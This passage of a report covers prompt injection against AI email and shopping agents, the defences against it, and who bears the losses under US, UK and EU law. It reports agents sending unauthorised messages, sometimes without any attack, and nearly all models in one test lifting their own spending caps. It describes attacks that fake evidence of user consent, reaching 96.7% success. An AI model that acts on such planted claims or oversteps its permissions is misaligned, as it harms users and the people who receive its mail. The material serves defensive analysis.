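Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant whose user had asked for something like a summary and hadn't authorised it to send anything. When they used ready-made emails, the assistant sent a reply in only 0.67% of cases. They then had another AI model write the emails, see how the assistant responded and try again, up to 45 times per scenario. This succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, mostly by presenting false evidence that the user had already agreed.

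The assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most effective of these emails also worked without changes on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6% of cases and on GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

The test made attacks easier than they would be in ordinary use. The attacker could read the assistant's standing instructions, which told it to send mail without asking the user whenever it judged this appropriate. Most scenarios also involved routine business, such as confirming that a document had arrived, and the same assistant might be much harder to trick into sending out a bank statement.

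Filters did badly on emails that falsely claimed the assistant had permission to act. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which made the false claim in one of them. Two of Meta's prompt injection filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores are unsurprising because the filters look for the typical wording of an attack, and the text of an email doesn't show whether its claims are true.

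Extra training against prompt injection made Meta's Llama 3.3 more likely to reply to emails that falsely claimed permission. When the user had asked only for a summary, the original model replied to 54.0% of these emails, and the version with extra training replied to 88.2%. Neither version sent anything in response to 4,300 cruder injections, but the version with extra training warned the user about only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the original. This is a single older model, so it is weak evidence about training in general, but it shows that a defence against one kind of attack can make a model more vulnerable to another.

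### What the newest models resist

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document describing its tests of the model, Anthropic reports that resistance to prompt injection improved more than any other measure of agent safety. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that in a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison doesn't show how often attacks still work.

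Earlier models did much worse at some tasks. VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, including tests of an agent that operated a computer through its screen.

| Test | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Browser tasks, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0% |
| Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| The same | Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
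| The same | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Operating a computer, 1 attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer, 200 attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% |
| Sending an unauthorised email, up to 45 attempts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% |
| The same, using emails written to fool Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 63.3% |

Progress on browser tasks is large, but the true attack success rate may still be above zero. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of up to about 2.3% could produce no successes. Real attackers choose whatever works best, so their success rate could be higher. The figures also don't cover Anthropic's newer models, such as the two that *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

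The email results are much worse, but they come from older models and a different kind of attack. A model could reliably ignore planted orders and still act on a false claim about what its user wants. Running the email test on Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra would show how much of the gap comes from the newer models and how much from the type of attack.

### Why a 1% success rate may be too high

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* covers an earlier result for Anthropic's browser extension, in which 1% of attacks succeeded when the attacker combined several known techniques. The article calls this "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

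Repetition is one reason. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each malicious email independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Sending 100 emails costs an attacker almost nothing. To keep the overall chance below 5%, the success rate per email would have to be no more than about one in 2,000.

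Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the risk when the attempts are alike, because a model that ignores an email once will often ignore the same email again. Against Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts and almost 100% after 200. In the test, it had reached only 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A provider may also notice repeated failures and block the sender.

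The formula understates the risk when attackers improve. In the email test, ready-made emails succeeded 0.67% of the time. At that rate, 45 independent attempts would have about a 26% chance of at least one success, but the attacking model reached 96.7%. Most of the difference came from its better first emails, which worked 61.4% of the time, and it then learned from its failures.

Attacks on different users can also succeed or fail together, because their agents may run on the same model. Suppose a million people each receive one hostile email with a 1% chance of working. The expected number of victims is 10,000 whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if they all receive the same email and their agents respond in much the same way, the number could be close to zero or close to a million, so the average rate is a poor guide to the worst case.

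### Narrower permissions

Limits outside the model still work when an attacker fools the model. The simplest limit is to remove a tool. An agent that can read mail and write drafts, but not send them, can't email phishing links to the user's contacts or resign on the user's behalf. The user has to send every reply, so the agent is much less convenient. Even read-only access leaves risks, because the agent can still write a false summary, and it may leak data by loading an image or a link.

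Permissions can also limit what the agent reads. OpenAI recommends using Atlas in "logged-out mode", where the agent isn't signed in to the user's accounts, for any task that doesn't need them. An agent could compare running shoes this way and leave the user to log in and pay. It couldn't see the user's order history or member discounts, but an attacker who hid instructions in a review could steal much less.

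Another option is a list of approved recipients. Ordinary software checks each outgoing message and blocks it if the recipient's address isn't on the list, regardless of the model's output. This would have stopped the agent in the earlier example from forwarding bank statements to a stranger. But it would also stop the agent from answering a new customer until the user added the address.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that approving everyone in the same company as a recipient would keep data inside the company but wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from asking a colleague to approve something dangerous. That colleague may be the person the attacker most wants to reach.

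Telling an agent about its limits is less reliable than enforcing them in software. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads in which a colleague asked for an internal job that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user hadn't. Nobody was attacking the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the unauthorised message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, GPT-5.2 still sent it in 12% of scenarios, while the other two never did. Software that blocked unapproved addresses would have stopped all three from sending it.

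TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends this kind of enforcement, with application code checking every tool call against what the user has authorised.

### Separating reading from acting

Restricting an agent's permissions gives limited protection, because an agent that answers mail needs to read private messages and send replies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that once an agent has read a stranger's text, that text can't trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, but think agents built for a particular job can.

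One of their designs has the agent make its plan before it reads anything from outsiders. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan has two steps: read the calendar, then email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, though it can still change what the email says. This design would probably have prevented the resignation letter, because a plan for drafting an out-of-office reply wouldn't include emailing the CEO.

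Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness if it fixes its plan before reading any mail, because strangers' messages should rarely determine what it does. That seems optimistic for a request like "answer what is urgent", where the agent can't know whom to answer until it has read the mail. A plan that allows any reply to anyone offers much less protection.

A stricter design uses two models. The first plans the work and uses the tools but never sees text from strangers. The second reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software holds the second model's results and lets the first refer to them without seeing them, so the first can order a draft sent to an address without reading either. The second model can still write a bad draft. If it has access to private mail, a hostile email could get it to include some of that mail in the reply.

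The same approach works for product reviews. If one model reads all the reviews together, an instruction in a single hostile review can lead it to recommend a rival product. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead have a model read each review separately and report only on fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". Software then adds up the results. A hostile review can do no more than an ordinary fake review could, because it affects only its own product's score. However, somebody has to choose the categories in advance, and a person buying their first tent may not know which ones matter.

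In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar design on agents that take actions. The model that reads the stranger's text can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, none of which can carry an instruction.

The shopping test used WebShop, the simulated shop from the backdoor studies, and an agent running on GPT-4o. The reading model scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The shopping agent received only the median scores and the number of reviews. The attack was a review written to scare the agent away from a product it would otherwise have bought.

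| Agent | Task success without protection | With protection | Attack success without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings by email | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The protection doesn't appear to make the shopping agent perform worse, but the test wasn't well suited to detecting a drop in performance. WebShop has no reviews of its own, so Jacob and colleagues had an AI model write them, and the agent failed most of its tasks with or without the protection. A real review might mention that the shoes run half a size small, and reducing the review to two scores would remove that detail.

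The 0% also applies only to attacks in reviews. The shopping agent still read the rest of the product page directly, including the description. In a marketplace where sellers write their own descriptions, a dishonest seller could put an instruction there instead.

The bug-fixing result shows that this protection can hurt an agent's performance when the stranger's exact words matter. The scheduling agent needed only a list of possible times, which fits easily into a fixed format, but a bug report is hard to reduce to a few choices. Answering general email is probably more like fixing bugs than scheduling, so the protection could make an email agent much less useful.

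Jacob and colleagues note that their method doesn't prevent deception. A review that falsely praises a product can get a 10 from the model that reads it, even when that model works as intended. Using the median score limits the effect of one such review, but a seller could still raise the median by buying fifty of them.

### Caps, single-use cards and purchase mandates

Payment controls limit how much money a fooled agent can lose. The simplest control is a spending cap. An $80 cap blocks the $5,000 transfer demanded on one of the hostile pages Unit 42 found, but not a $3 payment for a fake licence. The agent must not be able to change the cap, since nearly all the models in the Cornell Tech and Yale test lifted theirs.

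A single-use card has a number that stops working after one payment. If the agent types that number into a fake shop's checkout, the scammer can take that payment but can't charge the card again or sell a working number. The card also prevents unwanted renewals, though it may be a nuisance for subscriptions the user wants. It doesn't protect a name, address or date of birth the agent enters on the same page.

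A purchase mandate is a digital record of what the user has approved, with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates. The user can sign either a finished basket or conditions set in advance, such as "running shoes, size 9, up to $80, delivered to my home". The payment company can then refuse any purchase that doesn't match what the user signed.

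That mandate would block an order for three pairs instead of one, a delivery to a stranger's address, or the purchase of a font licence. It wouldn't block a purchase from a fake shop that offered the right shoes for $62, unless it also named the shops the agent could use. It also wouldn't have prevented the agent from paying $74 instead of $68, because both prices meet the conditions. More detailed conditions give more protection, but specifying everything could take the user as much effort as doing the shopping.

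Mandates also need support from the shop and the payment company, so they may have no effect when an agent orders through a shop's ordinary web pages, as most agents now seem to do.

### What a confirmation has to show

Many products rely on the user to catch whatever the other safeguards miss. TechRepublic recommends requiring human approval for payments, password use and data exports. OpenAI advises users to check that the action is correct and that any information being shared is appropriate, which they can do only if the confirmation shows them enough detail.

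Before approving an email, the user needs to see every recipient's full address, the complete text and any attachments. A prompt like "Send the notes to Dana?" isn't enough, because it doesn't show the notes or which Dana will receive them. For a purchase, the user needs to see the shop's web address, the item, the total with fees, the delivery address and any renewal terms. Showing where a request came from would also help, because a user who sees that the recipient came from an outside email has a reason to check more carefully.

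Software should take these details directly from the action the agent is about to take. If the agent writes the description itself, the user may approve something different from what the agent will do. A hijacked agent could request approval to "send the meeting notes to Dana" while preparing to send bank statements to a stranger. The same model would be writing the description and carrying out the attack, so the user would have no independent information. This is plausible, given that the agent in F-Secure's test gave its user little information about the leak.

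Users can miss an attack even when the confirmation they see is accurate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked assistant could hide private data in a reply in a form that even a careful reader can't see. The altered postmark-mcp tool added its secret copy after the agent had handed over the email, so a confirmation would have shown nothing wrong. A user may also fail to recognise a fake shop when the confirmation correctly shows the item, the price and the web address.

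Checking an email draft is fairly easy on a computer, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that it is much harder through a voice assistant. Few people would listen to a long email and its recipients' addresses read aloud before every reply.

### Approving out of habit

People who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them, because experience could teach them that checking is rarely needed. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user is asked to confirm 20 emails a day on 250 working days a year, and two of those 5,000 requests are hostile. A user who always clicks "approve" would make the right choice 99.96% of the time, but would approve both hostile requests.

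Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. This is a reasonable judgement, but they didn't measure how often it happens. Two experiments described earlier offer indirect evidence, since people rarely noticed that an agent was compromised and some followed advice they didn't trust. But participants didn't have to approve hundreds of similar actions over several weeks, so the results can't show how quickly attention fades.

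Asking users for approval less often might help. A product could send routine replies to known contacts without asking and stop only for a new recipient, a new shop or an unusual attachment. A request for approval would then be a clearer sign of something unusual. But an attacker could stick to actions the product treats as routine, such as sending a short message to a colleague. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes "Elevated Risk" labels that OpenAI introduced in February for potentially dangerous actions, such as opening external links. Labels like these could draw users' attention to risky actions, provided they don't appear so often that users start to ignore them.

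### Which safeguard limits which harm

Combining safeguards makes sense because they fail in different ways. A filter for planted instructions does nothing against a product page that is truthful but slanted, because the page contains no instructions. A better protection against such pages is software that makes the agent write down the user's wishes and check its search against them before paying. This software helped a great deal in the CAVEAT tests.

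| Safeguard | Harms it limits | Harms it leaves | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and filters against planted instructions | Most hijacking | False claims, fake shops, slanted pages | Some genuine requests refused |
| Read-only mailbox | Spam, phishing and deleted mail | False summaries, leaks through links or images | Sending every reply |
| Logged-out browsing | Theft of account data, purchases through accounts | Bad recommendations | No order history or member prices |
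| Approved recipients | Mail sent to strangers | Phishing of approved contacts | Adding each new contact |
| Plan made before reading | Extra actions, changed recipients | Altered text in planned emails | Poor fit for open-ended requests |
| Separate reader with fixed outputs | Hijacking through the text it reads | Fake reviews, text that bypasses the reader | Lost detail |
| Spending cap | Large losses | Small payments, fake shops below the cap | Some wanted purchases blocked |
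| Single-use card | Repeat charges, resale of the card number | The first payment, stolen identity details | Trouble with wanted subscriptions |
| Signed purchase mandate | Wrong items, quantities or addresses | Fake or overpriced offers that meet the terms | Specifying the purchase |
| Confirmation showing the actual action | Visible mistakes in recipient, content or price | Convincing fakes, hidden data, habitual approval | Time and attention |
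| Check against the user's stated wishes | Steering by truthful presentation | False product information | Stating preferences clearly |

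## Consent, liability and who bears the loss

Users often connect a mailbox or a card to an agent with a few clicks. When the agent later sends or buys something the user didn't want, who pays depends largely on what banks and courts think the user agreed to by clicking.

### Three kinds of consent

Permission to use a tool is general. Someone who saves a card so that an agent can buy running shoes has let it use the card, but hasn't agreed to any particular shop or price. Similarly, someone who lets an agent send mail hasn't agreed to any particular message.

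Approval of a particular act is much narrower. A user who sees the shoes, the shop's address and the $74 total, then clicks "buy", has agreed to that purchase, provided the confirmation accurately showed what the agent was about to do.

To a bank, an approval based on false information looks the same as any other. A user who approves a $62 purchase from a fake shop would have refused had they known the truth, but the bank sees only the approval. Under contract law, people can usually cancel a deal if the other side lied to get it, but payment law protects them less. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), fraudsters had deceived a woman into sending £700,000 abroad, and the UK Supreme Court held that her bank had no duty to refuse an instruction that she had clearly given herself.

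When an agent shops unsupervised, the user may have given only general permission, and nobody approves the particular purchase. A fraudulent seller then misleads the agent rather than the user. Payment laws were mostly written before agents could make purchases this way.

### Debit and credit cards in the United States

Regulation E covers debit card payments and most other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or login to, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. In the official commentary's example, the consumer bears the loss when a relative or co-worker who was given the card spends more than the consumer allowed.

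*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same rule to AI. If the user gave an agent their login, the law presumes that the agent's payments are authorised, even when they go beyond what the user intended. Goodwin considers this question "largely settled" between users and banks, and expects the harder disputes to be between users and the platforms that start the payments.

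Liability looks less settled when an outsider has hijacked the agent. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the agent isn't one. The bank could argue that the user started the payment with a software tool, or that the provider started it with a login the user had supplied. The user could reply that the attacker started it without permission. The commentary gives this reply some support, because it treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief got the card or login through fraud or robbery. But an attacker who hijacks an agent may never see the card number. A court would have to decide whether the hijacking was more like robbing a co-worker of the user's card or talking the co-worker into a foolish payment.

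If the transfer was unauthorised, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50. Waiting longer can raise this limit to $500. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it can lose everything taken after those 60 days. Customers can easily miss this deadline if the transfer is too small to notice, such as a $3 payment.

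Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits the user's loss from unauthorised use to $50. But a charge counts as authorised if whoever used the card had "apparent" authority, meaning that the cardholder's conduct gave others reason to believe that person had permission. A shop that receives the correct card details from a user's agent could argue that the agent had this authority. The argument would be much weaker if the shop had planted the instruction to buy. The commentary also counts a charge as unauthorised if somebody started the transaction through fraud, which fits a hijacking better than the equivalent text in Regulation E does.

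Both sets of rules require the bank to prove that a disputed payment was authorised before it can hold the customer liable. In November 2026, Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for both sets.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In the UK and the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer loses at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU. Showing that somebody used the right card and password doesn't necessarily prove that the payer consented.

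Customers lose this protection if they were grossly negligent with their login details. Giving an agent a banking password might count as gross negligence, but that would be harsh if the agent came from a well-known company that invited people to connect their accounts. Licensed "payment initiation services" avoid the problem, because banks have to let them start payments with the customer's consent. If such a payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer, then recovers the money from the service if the service was at fault. This rule applies only if the agent's provider holds such a licence, and many agents instead enter a saved card number on a shop's website.

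UK banks must also refund many victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000, but only for bank transfers and only when a fraudster deceived the customer. It is unclear whether deceiving the customer's agent would count.

### A hijacking, a fake shop and a dearer pair of shoes

The table applies these rules to three cases. In each, the user had saved a card with the agent but didn't approve the particular payment.

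| Case | US debit card | US credit card | UK and EU cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction makes the agent pay a stranger $500 | Unsettled, with the rule on shared logins favouring the bank | Unsettled, with a better argument for the user | Unsettled, depending on what counts as consent and negligence |
| Agent buys $62 shoes from a fake shop and nothing arrives | Probably authorised; refund depends on the card network's rules | User can dispute the charge for non-delivery | Probably authorised; refund usually depends on the card network's rules |
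| Agent pays $74 after truthful steering, although another shop charges $68 | User bears the $6 | User bears the $6 | User bears the $6 or returns the shoes |

A hijacked payment is the clearest wrong, but the user's right to a refund for it is among the least certain. The user has a stronger claim if the agent leaks the card number and a thief uses it directly, because the thief had no authority and the agent didn't make the payment. The claim is weaker if the hijacked agent buys something for the user, as agents often did in StakeBench. The user receives the product, so a bank could argue that the user benefited and that neither US definition of unauthorised use applies.

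For the fake shop, a US credit card protects the user better than a debit card because non-delivery is a "billing error", which the user can dispute even if the purchase was authorised. The user normally has to write to the card company within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. Regulation E also lets customers report errors, including an "incorrect" transfer. Another law firm's briefing, Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), warns that banks may unwittingly cover agents' mistakes this way. The shoe purchase seems unlikely to count as an "incorrect" transfer, since the bank sent the requested amount to the requested shop.

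In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company share liability when a shop breaks its contract or misrepresents what it sells. It covers items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, so it wouldn't help with the shoes but could help with a laptop.

The steered purchase is authorised under all these rules. Shoppers in the UK and EU can usually cancel an online order within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though return postage could easily cost more than $6. The US has no general right like this. This outcome seems acceptable when the seller told the truth, but much less so when the seller paid the agent's provider for the sale and nobody told the user.

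### What regulators have done in 2026

US federal regulators have mostly left the question open. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) reported in September that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach.

California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), published on 8 December. The law behind Regulation E forbids agreements in which consumers waive their rights under it. A bank could argue that its terms don't waive any rights and only warn customers about the rule on shared logins. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how the law classifies a payment made by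 a hijacked agent. That question is unsettled, which may be why lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched the Mills Review in January to study AI's long-term effects on retail finance. *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, from the trade body the Payments Association, reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee has called for full FCA guidance on AI and consumer protection. The association still describes liability for agents' purchases as unresolved.

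### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, six banks published principles for shopping by AI agents: Bank of America and Capital One from the US, NatWest from the UK, ING from the Netherlands, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and ASB Bank from New Zealand. Commonwealth Bank owns ASB, so the six banks belong to five banking groups.

In Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), banks said that customers were keen on AI shopping agents, but that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Customers worried that an agent might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam, and didn't know whom to ask for help afterwards. The banks also warned that an agent may ask for a customer's card details and type them straight into a website, or steer the customer towards a payment method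 with weaker protection.

The banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, to be more open about how agents make decisions and to protect customer data. They also want shoppers and merchants to be free to choose between services that work with one another. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) describes a further request for an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority they gave the agent and what happened before and after payment.

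That record would help both honest customers and banks. Panellists at a banking conference in November discussed how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated to software. As PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains, the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The record would also contain a lot about people's shopping, so it matters who may read it.

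The banks have their own reasons to raise these concerns. They pay many of the refunds, and they earn money when customers pay by card. An agent that moves customers to another payment method threatens that income and may also put consumers at risk. Pizzolato (2026), in *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, quotes payment experts who think deals between card networks and AI companies have put banks on the defensive. Pizzolato (2026) also reports, in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, that financial technology companies were already pressing ahead by the time the six banks published their principles.

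F-Secure's test, in which an agent entered personal details on a phishing page, supports the warning's concern about data. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that four of the largest US banks turn away agents that use a customer's login. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, names Bank of America as one of them. Blocking agents protects customers from hijacked transfers, but it also keeps rival companies out of their accounts, which fits the banks' commercial interests.

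### What providers, card networks and merchants offer

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, reports that banks treat an authorised agent's mistaken purchase as the customer's responsibility. It names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI, but doesn't give the conditions. Kiplinger's main source, Aaron Painter, runs an identity-verification company that could benefit from tighter checks on agents, but Painter's advice to give an agent its own account with a limited balance is still sensible.

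Providers' general terms can limit how much users recover. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the past year, whichever was more. For someone who had paid $20 a month for the full year, the cap would be $240, far less than a $5,000 transfer. Those terms predate OpenAI's Wallet and may not reflect its current policy on payments. Consumer law can also override such limits in some countries.

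Technology companies and card networks have mostly offered ways to prove what the user wanted, rather than general promises to repay. The published case for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is that an open standard would let companies share more information about each transaction. In September, EMVCo, the card networks' technical standards body, released a draft framework for showing that a consumer delegated authority to an agent (EMVCo, 2026). Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* describes people's reluctance to delegate as the main limit on agent shopping, so card networks have a commercial reason to make it feel safe.

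Better proof of authorisation could make a scam harder for the user to dispute. A signed mandate for "running shoes up to $80" would be good evidence that the user authorised the $62 purchase from a fake shop.

Merchants worry that an honest shop could ship an order, then lose both the goods and the money when the customer says the agent acted alone. Under card network rules, online merchants usually bear the cost of fraudulent card payments unless extra checks confirmed the buyer's identity. The Payments Association advises retailers to settle their own policies before industry standards are final.

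These efforts mostly check the buyer. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, notes that the industry has done far less to verify sellers. A scam-detection service found copies of established British shops in ChatGPT's shopping results, and verifying the buyer's agent wouldn't have exposed any of them.

### People who receive the mail or appear in it

The attacker is most clearly responsible for a phishing email sent by a hijacked agent. But recipients who lose money will seldom find the attacker, and are likely to seek compensation from the person whose name is on the message.

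People who lose money because of a hijacked agent's message generally couldn't recover it from the agent's user without showing that the user had been careless. Leaving an agent running after several contacts had complained might count as careless, but using a popular agent as its provider intended probably wouldn't. Businesses are less able to avoid liability by blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about a discount. Nobody had hijacked that chatbot, so the case only indirectly supports making a business pay for a hijacker's message.

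A compromised agent might also accept a deal that harms its user. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms, so the supplier might be able to hold the user to the deal. If the supplier planted the instruction that made the agent accept, the user could argue fraud. If a third party planted it and the supplier relied on the acceptance honestly, either the user or the supplier has to bear the loss, although both are innocent.

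The provider's liability limits bind only users who accepted its terms. Strangers who received the mail are not bound by them, but they also have no contract with the provider to enforce, so they would have to prove negligence or a defective product. New EU product liability rules, which cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, allow compensation for destroyed personal data. That might help someone whose agent deleted family mail, but the rules do not cover money that a recipient sends to a scammer.

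The US SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. A phishing email that a compromised agent sends to a user's colleague seems to qualify, though a developer might argue that the attacker intended the message. The rule would be harder to apply to the user's own losses, because the user isn't obviously a third party.

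Data-protection law gives people whose information leaks somewhat clearer rights, at least in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart require organisations that handle personal data to secure it. An organisation responsible for the data must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. People whose data leaked can claim compensation from an organisation that broke the rules.

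The GDPR exempts a private person sorting their own mail, but not a company that provides the tools for it. If details of a friend's illness leak from someone's mailbox, the friend could therefore have a GDPR claim against the provider but not against the user. When an employee uses an agent at work, the employer usually has the main duties and the provider has some of its own. A successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that the organisation must show that its measures were appropriate. This helps victims who can't see inside the provider's systems.

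The US has no general federal privacy law. State laws require notice of many breaches, but they often cover only listed types of information, such as Social Security and bank account numbers, so they may not cover a leaked personal secret.

### When the provider takes money from the seller

Undisclosed sponsorship is mainly a matter for consumer law. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and its guidance calls for clear disclosure of payments that could affect how people judge an endorsement. EU and UK law ban search results that hide paid advertising or payment for a higher ranking. A shopping agent's recommendation looks much like a search result, but courts may have to decide whether the ban applies when the agent buys a product without showing the user a list.

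The EU's AI Act also requires many systems to disclose that they are AI, but a shopper still doesn't learn from this who is paying for the recommendation. A clear advertising label may not be enough either, because it had little measurable effect in the book experiment. A stronger rule would forbid a provider from claiming to act for the user while secretly taking money to favour a seller. The law already treats many human advisers roughly this way, and the rule would still allow openly sponsored assistants.

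### Where the loss should fall

The case for making the provider pay is strongest for hijacking. The provider trains the model, can see what the model read, and can fix a weakness for every user at once. If users bear the losses, the provider has less reason to spend money on preventing them. Suppose one agent purchase in 1,000 goes to a fake shop and loses the user $60, an average of 6 cents per purchase. A check that costs 2 cents per purchase would stop half of these losses, saving 3 cents. If the provider bore the whole loss, it would gain 1 cent per purchase by adding the check. If it bore only half, it would save 1.5 cents and have no direct financial reason to add the check, even though the check would save more than it costs overall.

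Full liability could also make providers too cautious. They might let their agents buy only from well-known shops, which would hurt honest new ones, or ask for so many confirmations that users stop reading them. Some users would blame the agent for purchases they merely regretted. And the developer of a free email tool may have no money to pay a claim.

Merchants can screen reviews, remove planted instructions and describe their goods honestly, so making them pay for manipulated purchases gives them a reason to do so. This works for real shops, but a scammer's shop will have disappeared by the time anyone seeks repayment. An honest merchant also can't see that an outsider deceived the agent somewhere else, and merchants who have to pay for such cases may refuse orders from agents.

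Banks are easy for victims to find and can spread small losses over millions of customers. Rust's *Statement for the Record* (2026), for the Consumer Federation of America, describes how the CFPB used to press payment companies to deal with scams. In December 2024 the CFPB sued the company behind Zelle and three of its owner banks over an estimated $870 million in customer losses. It ordered Block, which owns Cash App, to pay $175 million the next month, but dropped the Zelle case in March 2025. The main argument against bank liability is that the bank doesn't control the agent or know what the user asked for. A bank's cheapest response to liability is to block agents, and large US banks have already begun to do that.

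Users choose the agent and its permissions, and bearing some of the loss gives them a reason to set a spending cap and check statements. But they can't inspect the model, and few notice when an agent has been compromised. Making them bear the whole loss would mostly punish them for not detecting the compromise, which most of them can't do.

The European rule for payment initiation services is a reasonable way to combine these arguments. For a hijacked payment, the bank would refund the user quickly and then recover the money from the agent's provider if its product was at fault. For a fake shop, the bank could recover the money from the payment company that accepted the shop as a customer, which can check who runs the shop more easily than the user can. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on a similar rule in November 2025, under which online platforms that knowingly leave fraudulent content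 up must repay banks that refund the victims. Users could still bear a small fixed amount, but if it were as high as the $50 in the US rules, someone who lost $3 would get nothing back. The $6 lost to truthful steering should stay with the user, because otherwise the provider would be insuring users against every purchase that wasn't the best available.
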